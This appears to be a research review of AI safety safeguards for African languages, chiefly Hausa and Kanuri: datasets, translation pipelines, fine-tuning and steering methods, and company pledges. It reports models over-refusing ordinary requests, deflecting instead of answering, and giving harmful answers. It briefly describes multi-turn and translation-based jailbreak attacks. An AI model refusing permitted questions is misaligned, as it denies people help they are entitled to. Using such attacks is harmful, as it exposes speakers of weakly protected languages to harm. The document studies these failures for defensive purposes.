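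HPLT v2 has about 19,000 English words for every word of Hausa and about a million for every word of Kanuri. The Kanuri text in Latin script would fill about two dozen novels, and some of it may be of little use. Its segments (roughly lines of text) average 229 words, compared with 27 in Hausa and 25 in English. Segments that long may come from word lists or badly extracted pages. Some of the text may not be Kanuri, since automatic language identification can produce many false labels for rare languages. The multilingual part of the successor collection, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), is about three times larger. If the Kanuri text grew by the same factor, it would still have only about 8 million words.

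Hausa has far more text, but much of it is formal. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) describes a Hausa corpus of about 690,000 words, 86% of them from BBC Hausa, Deutsche Welle and the newspaper Leadership. The survey also lists 270,000 documents from Nairaland, a Nigerian web forum, but its users mostly write in English, so the Hausa share is probably small.

*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a set of 5,898 translated Hausa news sentences that came from Iran. To better reflect the lives of Hausa speakers, the researchers added 2,767 newly translated sentences from news sites that cover Nigeria and West Africa. A model whose Hausa training data is mostly news may still perform poorly on messages people type to a chatbot.

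### Why counts of benchmarks mislead

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages appear in a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically appear in one to three. Only about 25 pairings of a language with a dataset concern safety or toxicity, and nearly all of them involve better-resourced languages. The survey concludes that safety coverage for low-resource languages is "effectively nonexistent".

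Onuoha and colleagues list seven datasets for Hausa, but few are much use for testing a chatbot. NaijaOffens reportedly contains 17,150 labelled tweets, but its makers never released them. The Hausa Offensive Content dataset is available only on request, with no stated size or licence. AfriSenti has 22,155 Hausa tweets, but its labels are for sentiment rather than harm, and its makers deleted offensive posts while collecting it. *LSR* has only 14 prompts.

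That leaves AfriHate, UbuntuGuard and TukaBench. When Onuoha and colleagues checked TukaBench's public release, it contained 300 of the 986 Hausa prompts. The missing 686 were the locally written requests and their code-switched versions, which are the hardest part to replace by translating an English benchmark. One advantage of keeping them private is that developers can't train on them.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes only three benchmarks under African-language safety, one of which mainly tests truthfulness. The review omits TukaBench, so its count is too low, but the gap with other regions is still large. SEALSBench, which covers nine Southeast Asian languages, has 266,000 prompts, or nearly 30,000 per language, compared with about 2,000 per language in AfriGuard.

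More datasets don't always mean more text. One Swahili dataset of political hate speech has 101,014 items, but its makers built it by merging and relabelling three older collections, two of which Onuoha and colleagues had already counted. A model that passes tests on several of these datasets may have been tested on many of the same tweets each time.

The most worrying gap is in data on self-harm. Of the six kinds of harm in the audit, only hate speech and harassment have examples written by Hausa speakers. For self-harm, Onuoha and colleagues found nothing in Hausa, not even translations. AfriGuard, which was not part of the audit, has ten categories, none specifically for self-harm. A company that wanted to check how its chatbot responds to someone writing about suicide in Hausa would therefore find little or no public data. A translated test could easily miss the indirect expressions people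 often use when they write about suicide.

### Why hate-speech data is not enough

AfriHate's labels don't match the task of a chatbot's guard model. Its annotators agreed well on the Hausa tweets (a kappa of 0.75), but they judged whether a post attacked or abused someone, while a guard model has to classify requests by what the user wants to do with the answer. A hate-speech classifier would probably let through a polite request for a fundraising letter from a fake charity, because the request contains no insult. It might also flag a student who quotes a slur to ask what it means.

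Tweets also lack a chatbot's reply, so a developer can't use them to train an output classifier on harmful instructions or to show a chat model what a good refusal looks like. AfriHate can still help a guard recognise abusive language and informal spelling, but it covers only a small part of the ways people might misuse a chatbot.

Onuoha and colleagues suggest that the available data may explain which attacks still work. Attacks that use a single translated request now mostly fail, and most of the Hausa and Swahili data consists of single messages. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time in Marx and Dunaiski's tests. UbuntuGuard has the only multi-turn safety data in Hausa, and language models wrote that data.

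The explanation is weak because multi-turn attacks worked about as well in English, which has far more data. Also, most of the single messages that Hausa speakers wrote are tweets, which would teach a model little about refusing to help with fraud. Onuoha and colleagues overestimate how much the single-request attacks have declined, because their starting figure, 83% in Swahili in 2023, does not come from translation alone. They acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect.

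### How the translation pipeline loses examples

Hausa safety data is scarce, so researchers usually machine-translate English examples. They may then use a program to score the translations, discard the worst, and have fluent speakers correct the rest (post-editing). UbuntuGuard shows how much can be lost in this process.

Abdullahi and colleagues took their source questions from the Amplify Initiative, a Google-led project that collected 8,091 questions written by professionals in seven languages. They used only English questions, then translated the resulting policies and conversations into eleven African languages.

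A method based on a GPT model then gave each translation a quality score out of 100. To choose a cut-off, four volunteers each checked the scores of 20 examples against their own reading, in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili or Yoruba. They found that translations scoring above 70 reliably preserved the meaning. Abdullahi and colleagues applied this cut-off to every language and kept a test item only if both its policy and its conversation passed.

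| Language | Average policy score | Items before | Items after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95.3 | 345 | 345 | 100% |
| Akan | 94.7 | 313 | 313 | 100% |
| Swahili | 93.3 | 435 | 435 | 100% |
| Zulu | 82.9 | 344 | 318 | 92% |
| Xhosa | 69.7 | 391 | 263 | 67% |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 468 | 278 | 59% |
| Yoruba | 54.3 | 317 | 144 | 45% |
| Luganda | 62.1 | 166 | 74 | 45% |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 144 | 39 | 27% |
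| Igbo | 42.6 | 388 | 98 | 25% |
| Tumbuka | 0.0 | 261 | 0 | 0% |

The filter removed 35% of the items overall and all of those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. Discarding bad translations is sensible, since a policy that has lost its meaning can't test anything. But guard models probably also do badly in languages that translation software handles badly, and a benchmark without Tumbuka can't reveal their failures in it. The eleven languages that went through the filter did not include Kanuri or Fulfulde.

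Filtering also makes the test easier. The remaining Hausa items are those that Google Translate handled well, and they probably have simpler sentences and more familiar vocabulary than the ones it got wrong.

Filtering translated data works better when the dataset is large. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered examples trained a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The filtering removed four fifths of the translations, and the same loss would leave a Hausa test set the size of UbuntuGuard's with fewer than 100 items.

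### Can the quality score be trusted?

Tumbuka conversations scored 0.4 on average, and Tumbuka policies scored exactly zero. Scores for bad translations would normally vary, with at least a few easy sentences translated correctly. Scores this uniform could mean that the translation step failed completely or that the scoring model couldn't process Tumbuka.

Researchers could test whether the scoring model works for Tumbuka by scoring translations they know to be good. *SMOL* (2025), a collection of professional translations into 115 under-represented languages, has 863 sentences and 66 longer texts in Tumbuka. If the model also scored these close to zero, then Abdullahi and colleagues dropped the language because of a faulty measurement. SMOL also covers Kanuri, so researchers could run the same check before using the score to filter Kanuri data.

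The scores for Ewe and Akan, two languages of Ghana, may be too high. Both scored higher than Swahili, while Yoruba and Igbo, which have far more web text than Ewe, scored much lower. Google Translate may be better at translating policies into Ewe, but a model that reads little Ewe could also give a high score because it misses errors. No volunteer checked the translations in Ewe or Akan. When the policies were in English, the tested models made more mistakes in Ewe than in any other language, possibly because of poor translations, the models' weak Ewe, or both.

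Abdullahi and colleagues also applied their rule for dropping whole languages less strictly than they describe. They write that they removed languages whose average policy or conversation score fell below the cut-off. Applying this rule consistently would also have removed Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Xhosa and Yoruba, leaving only four African languages. They instead kept the items that passed in those six languages, which was the better choice.

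Onuoha and colleagues criticise UbuntuGuard for releasing Hausa policies that fell below its own standard. This criticism fits the training set but not the test set. The average Hausa score of 66.4 was calculated before filtering, and every test item that remained scored above 70. Abdullahi and colleagues did not score the training items because scoring was expensive. If the 1,656 Hausa training items would have failed at the same rate as the test items, about 670 of them contain a poor translation.

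### What translation leaves out

Post-editing catches many errors, but not all. In a Swahili example from Azime and colleagues, an answer about registering a charity translates "promoters", meaning the charity's backers, as *watangazaji*, which usually means announcers or broadcasters. This mistake does not affect safety, but a similar one in a harmful request might.

Harmful wording is especially hard to preserve in translation. A human or machine translator may replace a threat or an insult with something milder, leaving the "unsafe" label on a sentence that is no longer unsafe. Azime and colleagues asked their annotators to check for such changes. Lemofouet and colleagues report that researchers working on Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, developed a translation method designed to preserve toxicity.

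Even a perfectly translated dataset covers only the harms that someone thought of in the source language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Isa Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A benchmark from the United States would be unlikely to mention those products, so translating it into Hausa would not reveal the problem. Such a benchmark would also be unlikely to include a scam that depends on a Nigerian exam board, or an idiom that sounds harmless to outsiders.

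Writing English scenarios about African countries solves part of this problem. Annotators rated 99.9% of AfriGuard's Hausa scenarios as plausible, but only 85% of the Wolof ones, which were set in French-speaking Senegal. The threshold was fairly low, at 3 out of 5. The Hausa annotators all lived in Nigeria, but their group's prompts also covered Niger, Chad, Cameroon and Benin. Their ratings are therefore good evidence that the scenarios about Kano, in Nigeria, are plausible, but much weaker evidence for those about Zinder, in Niger.

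### Finding and paying annotators

Azime and colleagues hired 30 annotators and 10 language coordinators for their 10 languages. They paid more than the average daily wage in each country, though that is a modest standard for people trained in linguistics or translation. UbuntuGuard relied on volunteers to check its translations.

Labelling costs little compared with training a model. At TukaBench's rate of 20 cents per label, three speakers could label a Kanuri set as large as AfriGuard's Hausa set for about $1,200. Correcting the translations, training the annotators and coordinating the work would cost extra. Finding qualified people is probably harder than paying them, particularly for languages with few trained translators.

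A lack of web text does not fully explain why Fulfulde has no safety dataset. HPLT v2 has 5.1 million words of Nigerian Fulfulde, compared with 5.5 million of Wolof and 4.7 million of Twi, and Fulfulde has more speakers than either. Azime and colleagues covered both Wolof and Twi. They chose languages partly by the supply of qualified annotators and by coverage in earlier datasets. These criteria make the work easier to staff and compare, but they also mean that languages without datasets tend to stay without them.

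Annotation can be distressing because annotators may read hundreds of requests about violence, sexual abuse and self-harm. Azime and colleagues gave their annotators safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. They also had a language model write the prompts, partly to reduce repeated exposure to such material, though this makes the text less natural.

The Hausa Offensive Content dataset used only one annotator per post to limit annotators' exposure to offensive posts, which made it impossible to measure how well annotators agreed. Onuoha and colleagues consider this defensible but note that languages with few annotators may end up with the least reliable labels. A compromise would be to have several people label a small random sample and one person label the rest.

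### Dialect, script and ownership

Every dataset in Onuoha and colleagues' audit uses the Latin alphabet, so there is no test of safeguards for Hausa in Ajami. HPLT v2 has only 245 Kanuri documents in Arabic script, and its only Fulfulde text is Nigerian Fulfulde in Latin script. It has no Fulfulde text in Adlam or labelled as any of the other eight varieties. Anyone creating a Fulfulde safety dataset has to choose a variety and a script, and should state both in the dataset's name or description. Otherwise, a company could cite a test of Nigerian Fulfulde as evidence about users in Senegal.

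Ownership of the data is often unclear. People who post public tweets probably never expected them to be used to train a classifier, and companies are unsure whether they may use a dataset with no stated licence. Website owners can also forbid the use of their text. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* reports that most web text in Fongbe, a language of Benin, is religious material from the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, whose terms prohibit machine learning and data mining. Excluding one such site could remove much of a small language's text.

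An open licence lets any company improve its Hausa safeguards at no cost, but the company then owes nothing to the people who wrote and labelled the examples. A restrictive licence could give them payment or a say in how others use the data, though some companies might then leave Hausa out of their safeguards. Kanuri speakers who help create a set of examples labelled as extremist also have a strong interest in who receives it, because security forces could use it to build a tool for searching people's messages.

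## Training and steering models to refuse in African languages

With enough Hausa examples, a developer can change the chat model itself instead of relying on a separate guard. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Another method, steering, adjusts the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have tried both in African languages, mostly on open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models usually refused more harmful requests afterwards, but some also refused many more harmless ones, and some of the apparent refusals were only confused replies.

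### HausaSafeLM

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) introduces HausaSafeLM, a set of 10,000 Hausa examples used to train the open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. The examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public English safety dataset, and were translated with Google Translate. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the translations and left the other 7,000 unchanged.

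The editors fixed the grammar, adjusted the formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. They also restored harmful wording that machine translation had softened in the rejected replies and made sure the preferred replies were refusals.

The researchers dropped four of the original 19 kinds of harm as irrelevant to Hausa speakers: copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse. They kept economic crime, so the data still covers some fraud. Dropping privacy seems a mistake, since exposing the private messages of someone around Lake Chad can put them in danger.

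### Learning from a preferred and a rejected reply

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the prompt and the preferred reply. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also uses the rejected reply. It does without the separate reward model of ordinary preference training and instead adjusts the model to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

loss = −E[log σ(*β* log(*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − *β* log(*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)))].

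| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The prompt |
| *y*<sub>w</sub>, *y*<sub>l</sub> | The preferred ("winning") and rejected ("losing") replies |
| *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*\|*x*) | The probability of reply *y* under the model in training |
| *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*\|*x*) | The same probability under a frozen copy from before this stage |
| *β* | A constant; larger values keep the model closer to the frozen copy |
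| σ | A function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| E | The average over all training examples |

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training makes the preferred reply half as likely as before and the rejected reply a hundredth as likely. The loss falls to 0.52, even though the model has become less likely to write the good Hausa refusal. This can happen because DPO rewards the gap between the two replies and doesn't directly require fluent Hausa.

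### What the training changed

Lemofouet and colleagues tested five versions of the model on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Google's Gemini judged all the replies. The table gives scores for helpfulness and language quality from 0 to 100, with half credit for partial help or medium quality.

| Version | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | False refusal rate | Helpfulness, harmless prompts | Language quality, harmful prompts |
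|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, all 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO, all 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The untrained model's perfect refusal rate is misleading, because the judge rated 96.2% of its refusals as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model seemed safe mainly because it could hardly write Hausa.

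Fine-tuning on the corrected examples made the refusals more readable, but the model also began to refuse ordinary questions. When asked for the name of the Emir of Kano, for example, it gave an irrelevant refusal. With all 10,000 examples, the false refusal rate fell by 16 percentage points, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share of replies to harmful prompts with medium or high language quality rose to 45%, though only about 25% were high quality.

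Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this improvement to the more varied Hausa in the larger set. But they write that the machine-translated pairs contain two safe replies rather than one safe and one unsafe. If so, many of those prompts were probably milder, and the preferred replies probably answered the question more often. The model may have refused less because it saw more examples of helping. The experiment can't show whether quality matters more than quantity, since the two sets differ in size, translation quality and perhaps the kind of example. Training on 3,000 uncorrected versions of the same examples would isolate the effect of post-editing.

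After DPO, false refusals fell to 11%, but about 95% of the replies to harmful prompts were again of low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the DPO formula, which is plausible, but both DPO versions scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure. The three models' published replies are also similar. When asked what *dahu* (a millet food) is, the untrained model and both DPO versions answered in Chinese, while both fine-tuned versions answered in Hausa.

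It would be odd for preference training to restore the untrained model's behavior so exactly. Low-rank adaptation, the method used here, stores the changes from training in a small separate set of weights. If the weights from the first stage did not load before the second stage or the test, the results would look much like these. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but someone should rule it out before concluding that DPO ruins a model's Hausa.

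A smaller problem is that the untrained model's false refusal rate of 9.6% can't come from 200 prompts, because that would be 19.2 refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues may have tested that version on a different number of prompts, so comparisons with it are only approximate.

### What the labels counted

The judge labelled each reply to a harmful prompt either "safe" or "unsafe", and the refusal rate is the share labelled "safe". Replies that gave harmless information or harmlessly changed the subject therefore also counted as refusals. In one published example, the user asks how to steal candles from a shop. Three of the five versions described the shop or produced repetitive nonsense instead of refusing, yet every version has a refusal rate of 100%.

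Faruna (2026) found in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* that the same Qwen model refused only 4% of harmful Hausa requests without extra training. The two studies used different prompts, but most of the difference between 4% and 100% probably comes from what each counted as a refusal.

The 100% figure is doubtful even as evidence that none of the 2,500 replies was harmful. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model refused to help steal the candles and then suggested ways to get them anyway. Gemini was the only judge, and no native speakers checked its labels. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 seems to have missed many harmful answers in Hausa.

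The labels for harmless prompts were lenient too. "Refused" included unhelpful non-answers, such as the reply in Chinese, so the false refusal rate partly measures poor Hausa. "Helpful" could include wrong answers, which could mislead a user more than unreadable ones if they were fluent. For example, one fine-tuned version wrote that *dahu* was an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated the answer helpful and its language high quality.

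### Starting with a model that knows the language

The best version of HausaSafeLM's model scored only 26 out of 100 for helpfulness. Safety training can't do much for a model that barely writes Hausa, so a developer might do better to start with one that has extra training on African languages. But *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Developers who adapt a model to Hausa or Kanuri should therefore retest its refusals in both English and the new language.

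Azime and colleagues used their AfriGuard data to fine-tune Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from Cohere, and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages. They trained each model in two ways. One used plain examples containing a prompt and a suitable reply, and the other used structured examples that made the model write a safety label and a harm category before replying.

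The table shows the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave the models' replies, on a scale of 0 to 100. The African-language figures are averages over ten languages, including Hausa.

| Model and training | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen, before | 50.5 | 39.4 | 70.5 |
| AfriqueQwen, plain examples | 73.9 | 55.0 | 83.0 |
| AfriqueQwen, structured examples | 38.5 | 19.1 | 65.0 |
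| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 50.3 | 35.3 | 78.4 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, plain examples | 68.7 | 47.3 | 84.4 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, structured examples | 66.4 | 46.0 | 84.5 |

Plain examples made both models safer and more fluent, so the trade-off in HausaSafeLM is not inevitable. The models could not have achieved these scores by refusing everything, because half of AfriGuard's prompts are harmless and the judge counted unjustified refusals as safety failures. The result was probably better because AfriGuard's helpful answers to harmless prompts trained the models to help as well as refuse.

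Azime and colleagues also tested whether the models could label prompts as safe or unsafe, which doesn't show whether they would refuse the unsafe ones. With plain examples, Tiny Aya Earth's F1 in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, even though those examples contain no labels. With structured examples, it reached 86.4.

Training on plain examples raised AfriqueQwen's F1 on English translations of the prompts from 41.8 to 82.0 but made it worse at naming the kind of harm. Structured examples made it better at naming the kind of harm but only modestly better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The modest gains are partly due to the test, which compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the start of the model's answer. After structured training, AfriqueQwen began its answers with the marker that preceded the label in its training examples. Its replies also became less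 safe and less fluent, which the test format can't explain.

AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8 even with plain examples. The training and test prompts were made in the same way, as with the small AfriGuard guards, so naturally written Hausa would be a harder test.

### Refusal anchoring

Faruna's method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no training and no African-language data. It takes the refusal direction computed from English prompts and adds some of it to the model's activations whenever they fall short of a set minimum:

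*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *h* · *v*) *v*.

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the English refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, *h* · *v* measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and *α* is the minimum value the method enforces for *h* · *v*. If *α* is 25 and a Hausa prompt scores 3, the method adds 22 units of *v*. It adds nothing if the prompt already scores above 25.

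The formula raises every prompt below the minimum to the same score, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, so a high minimum removes the difference that should separate the two. Faruna's results for Qwen2.5 7B in Hausa, from 100 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, are consistent with this concern.

| Minimum (*α*) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 2% |
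| 30 | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 45% | 34% |
| 70 | 55% | 50% |

At the strongest setting, the model refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. The paper's abstract puts the harm to ordinary use on Qwen below 8%, which is true of Igala but not of Hausa. In Igala, the model refused 51% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones at the same setting. In Swahili, the figures were 13% and 12%. In Arabic, refusals of harmful requests fell from 11% to 1%, and Faruna warns developers against using the method with an English direction in that language.

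Llama 3 8B did worse on harmless requests, refusing 98% of them in Hausa and all of them in several other languages. Its reported gains in refusing harmful requests can't all be right. Faruna gives a refusal rate of 22% in Hausa before steering and a gain of 82 points, which would put the rate after steering at 104%. The totals for Igbo, Swahili and Arabic also exceed 100%.

To avoid these false refusals, Faruna replaced the English direction with a narrower one from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. The chosen feature responded strongly to harmful English prompts and not at all to harmless ones. Using it raised Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful Hausa requests from 22% to 75%. Faruna did not measure how often this version refused harmless requests, but argues that such refusals can't have been common because the model's output probabilities changed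 too little. The KL divergence, which measures this change, was 0.93 in Hausa, and Faruna treats anything below 1 as safe. But Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa requests with a KL divergence of only 0.49, so a value below 1 does not rule out frequent false refusals.

The largest gains came from Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 percentage points in Hausa and 100 in Yoruba. Faruna did not measure false refusals for this model either, so it may have refused nearly everything. One annotator checked a sample of its flagged refusals and judged 92% in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most "refusals" were deflections that expressed uncertainty about the language, so steering can make a small model less likely to answer but doesn't enable it to decline in Hausa.

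The English refusal direction is a poor match for Hausa in Qwen2.5 7B by Oppong and colleagues' measure, but computing the direction from Hausa prompts instead may not help. Ivanova found that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model rarely refused, did not reliably produce refusals in any language tested.

### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Aziz and colleagues avoid some of these false refusals by checking the prompt first. A small classifier predicts from the model's activations whether the prompt is harmful. If so, the method adds the harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages; otherwise, it removes that direction. The researchers set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused, before and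 after steering.

| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% / 9% → 57% / 10% | 4% / 5% → 32% / 10% | 44% / 40% → 87% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% / 1% → 54% / 1% | 10% / 7% → 32% / 8% | 21% / 10% → 33% / 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% / 1% → 97% / 4% | 73% / 14% → 92% / 16% | 67% / 30% → 90% / 26% |

Refusals of harmful requests rose in every case, while refusals of harmless ones usually changed only slightly. Yoruba in Qwen is the weakest result, because the model still refused about half of all harmless requests. The judge, GPT-4o mini, tended to label replies as refusals when people did not. In a check of 600 replies, this accounted for 32 of its 45 errors, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

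The study did not include Hausa, but the method would be cheap to try. At TukaBench's rate, three speakers could label 64 examples for about $38. The method adds only about 1% to 2% to the model's response time. But only the model's owner or someone running an open model can use it.

A developer might not need examples in the target language. With Gemma, a classifier trained on examples in one low-resource language did almost as well in the others (an average F1 of 90.8, compared with 91.2 in the same language). Hausa examples might then help in Kanuri, if the model is already proficient enough in Kanuri. With Llama, the average fell from 80.4 in the same language to 62.8 in the others. Llama also became less selective when the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages, so a developer would need to test each model.

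### Training for consistency across languages

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, made a model's internal response to the same prompt more similar across languages, so that safety training in English would carry over to other languages. They used English prompts with preferred and rejected English replies, as in ordinary DPO, and translated only the prompts. This avoids having to write good Hausa refusals, the hardest part of making Hausa safety data.

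For each prompt, the method takes the activations at the last token in every language, passes them through a small trainable layer and scales each result to a length of 1. These lists of numbers form the columns of a matrix. Its singular values, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, from largest to smallest, show how the columns are spread over different directions. With two languages at right angles, both singular values are 1. If the two columns are identical, the values are about 1.41 and 0. The added loss rewards a large first value compared with the rest:

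consistency loss = −log(exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>/*τ*)).

The constant *τ* controls how sharply the loss favours the first value. Bu and colleagues average this loss over the prompts, multiply it by a weight and add it to the DPO loss. They trained on 2,835 prompts in ten languages, of which only Swahili is African.

The table shows two safety tests of Qwen2.5 7B. MPO is an earlier method that trains on translated prompts and replies.

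| Training | Safe replies, English, first test | Safe replies, Swahili, first test | Attack success rate, Swahili, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 6.1% | 30.8% |
| MPO | 81.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| DPO in English only | 99.4% | 7.2% | 25.1% |
| DPO with consistency loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 0.6% |

English safety training alone did little for Swahili, while the consistency loss brought it close to English. But the rise in safe Swahili replies on the first test, from 6.1% to 92.8%, probably overstates how much harm the method prevented, because many confused replies probably failed that test. GPT-4o judged both tests, but its score on the first also depended on helpfulness, while on MultiJail it could label a reply "invalid" if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence. After MPO training, only 4.4% of Swahili replies counted as safe on the first test, yet almost none counted as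 unsafe on MultiJail. With the consistency loss, unsafe Swahili replies on MultiJail fell from 30.8% to 0.6%, a smaller but still impressive change.

The safety tests contain no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the model also began to refuse ordinary questions in Swahili. This gap is serious because the method makes prompts look alike inside the model and trains on safety examples. Bu and colleagues tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 14 languages, but these reveal little about over-refusal. Qwen's average accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. The training replies were also all in English, so a model trained this way might refuse a Swahili speaker in English, which would count as safe but would be less useful to someone who needed help.

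Lemofouet and colleagues say the method transfers safety to both Swahili and Yoruba, but Bu and colleagues' main results include Yoruba only in the general-knowledge test, not in the safety tests. Average attack success also fell from 8.1% to 0.5% in five languages not used in training, but none of them is African.

A trial in Hausa would need little new data, because HausaSafeLM's prompts come from the same English dataset that Bu and colleagues used. For a trial in Kanuri, a developer would have to translate about 3,000 prompts and have Kanuri speakers check the translations. The test should include harmless requests and a separate label for deflections.

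## What equitable coverage would require of AI companies

A company that wants to protect Hausa speakers as well as it protects English speakers has to decide what "as well" means. It could give every language the same safeguards, aim for safeguards that make mistakes equally often in every language, or start with the languages in which failures would do the most harm. The choice can lead the company to spend a limited budget quite differently.

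### Three meanings of equity

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a month in Hausa and 20,000 in Kanuri, one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, and 2% of harmful requests in English get a harmful answer. These figures are invented.

| | Hausa | Kanuri |
|---|---|---|
| Does a guard model screen the messages? | Yes | No |
| Harmful requests a month | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share that get a harmful answer | 10% | 30% |
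| Harmful answers a month | 100 | 6 |

If equity means having the same safeguards, the company has done enough for Hausa and should extend its guard to Kanuri. This standard is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether the guard works. A company could meet it by running Llama Guard 3 on Kanuri messages, even though none of the eight languages Meta lists as supported is African.

If equity means equal error rates, AI companies need to improve their coverage of both Hausa and Kanuri. Kanuri needs more improvement because its error rate is 28 points above the English rate, compared with 8 points for Hausa. But error rates can be equal and still very high, as Gemini 3 Pro's were in HausaSafety.

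If the company prioritizes the language where harm is most likely, it would start with Hausa. Halving the rate of harmful answers would prevent 50 a month in Hausa and 3 in Kanuri. Kanuri would come first only if the average harmful answer did about 17 times as much damage there. That is conceivable because of the armed groups around Lake Chad, but many Hausa speakers live near them too. The drawback of this approach is that a small language could always come last.

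The harm calculation also leaves out attackers who don't speak Kanuri. They can write requests in it using machine translation, as Yong and colleagues did with Zulu in 2023. A language with weak safeguards could therefore attract harmful requests from anywhere, and the harm might reach people far from where the language is spoken.

If the model's Kanuri were so poor that it deflected most requests and gave a harmful answer to only 2% of them, its rate of harmful answers would match the English rate. A company that aimed only for equality on that measure would have nothing left to do, but Kanuri speakers would still have a chatbot that is useless for ordinary questions.

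None of these standards is enough alone, but they work fairly well together. A company could require a tested safeguard in every language its model can use, publish error rates so that outsiders can see the gaps, and use likely harm to decide which gaps to close first.

### What companies have promised

Several leading developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers. It lists no African developer. It also omits xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, although TukaBench found sizeable rates of harmful answers in Hausa from xAI's and DeepSeek's models.

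The companies voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI and to strengthen their evaluations across languages and cultures. The Indian news agency IANS reported that, under the second pledge, they will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, while "preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

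The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments leave companies a lot of discretion over the language evaluations. The Asia Group gives the next AI summit as the deadline for the usage findings but gives no deadline for the evaluations. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister who announced the commitments sets no target and names no oversight body. IANS describes the aim as better AI performance for diverse populations, so a company could plausibly claim to have kept the pledge by publishing general-knowledge scores in Swahili without testing refusals.

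Some published scores for African languages do not show how often a model gives harmful answers. OpenAI's Swahili and Yoruba results for gpt-oss-safeguard cover general knowledge, and Anthropic's Afrikaans results for Clio cover sorting conversations by topic. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra measure the right things, safe replies and over-refusal, but they would be much more useful to a Hausa speaker alongside the same two figures for Hausa.

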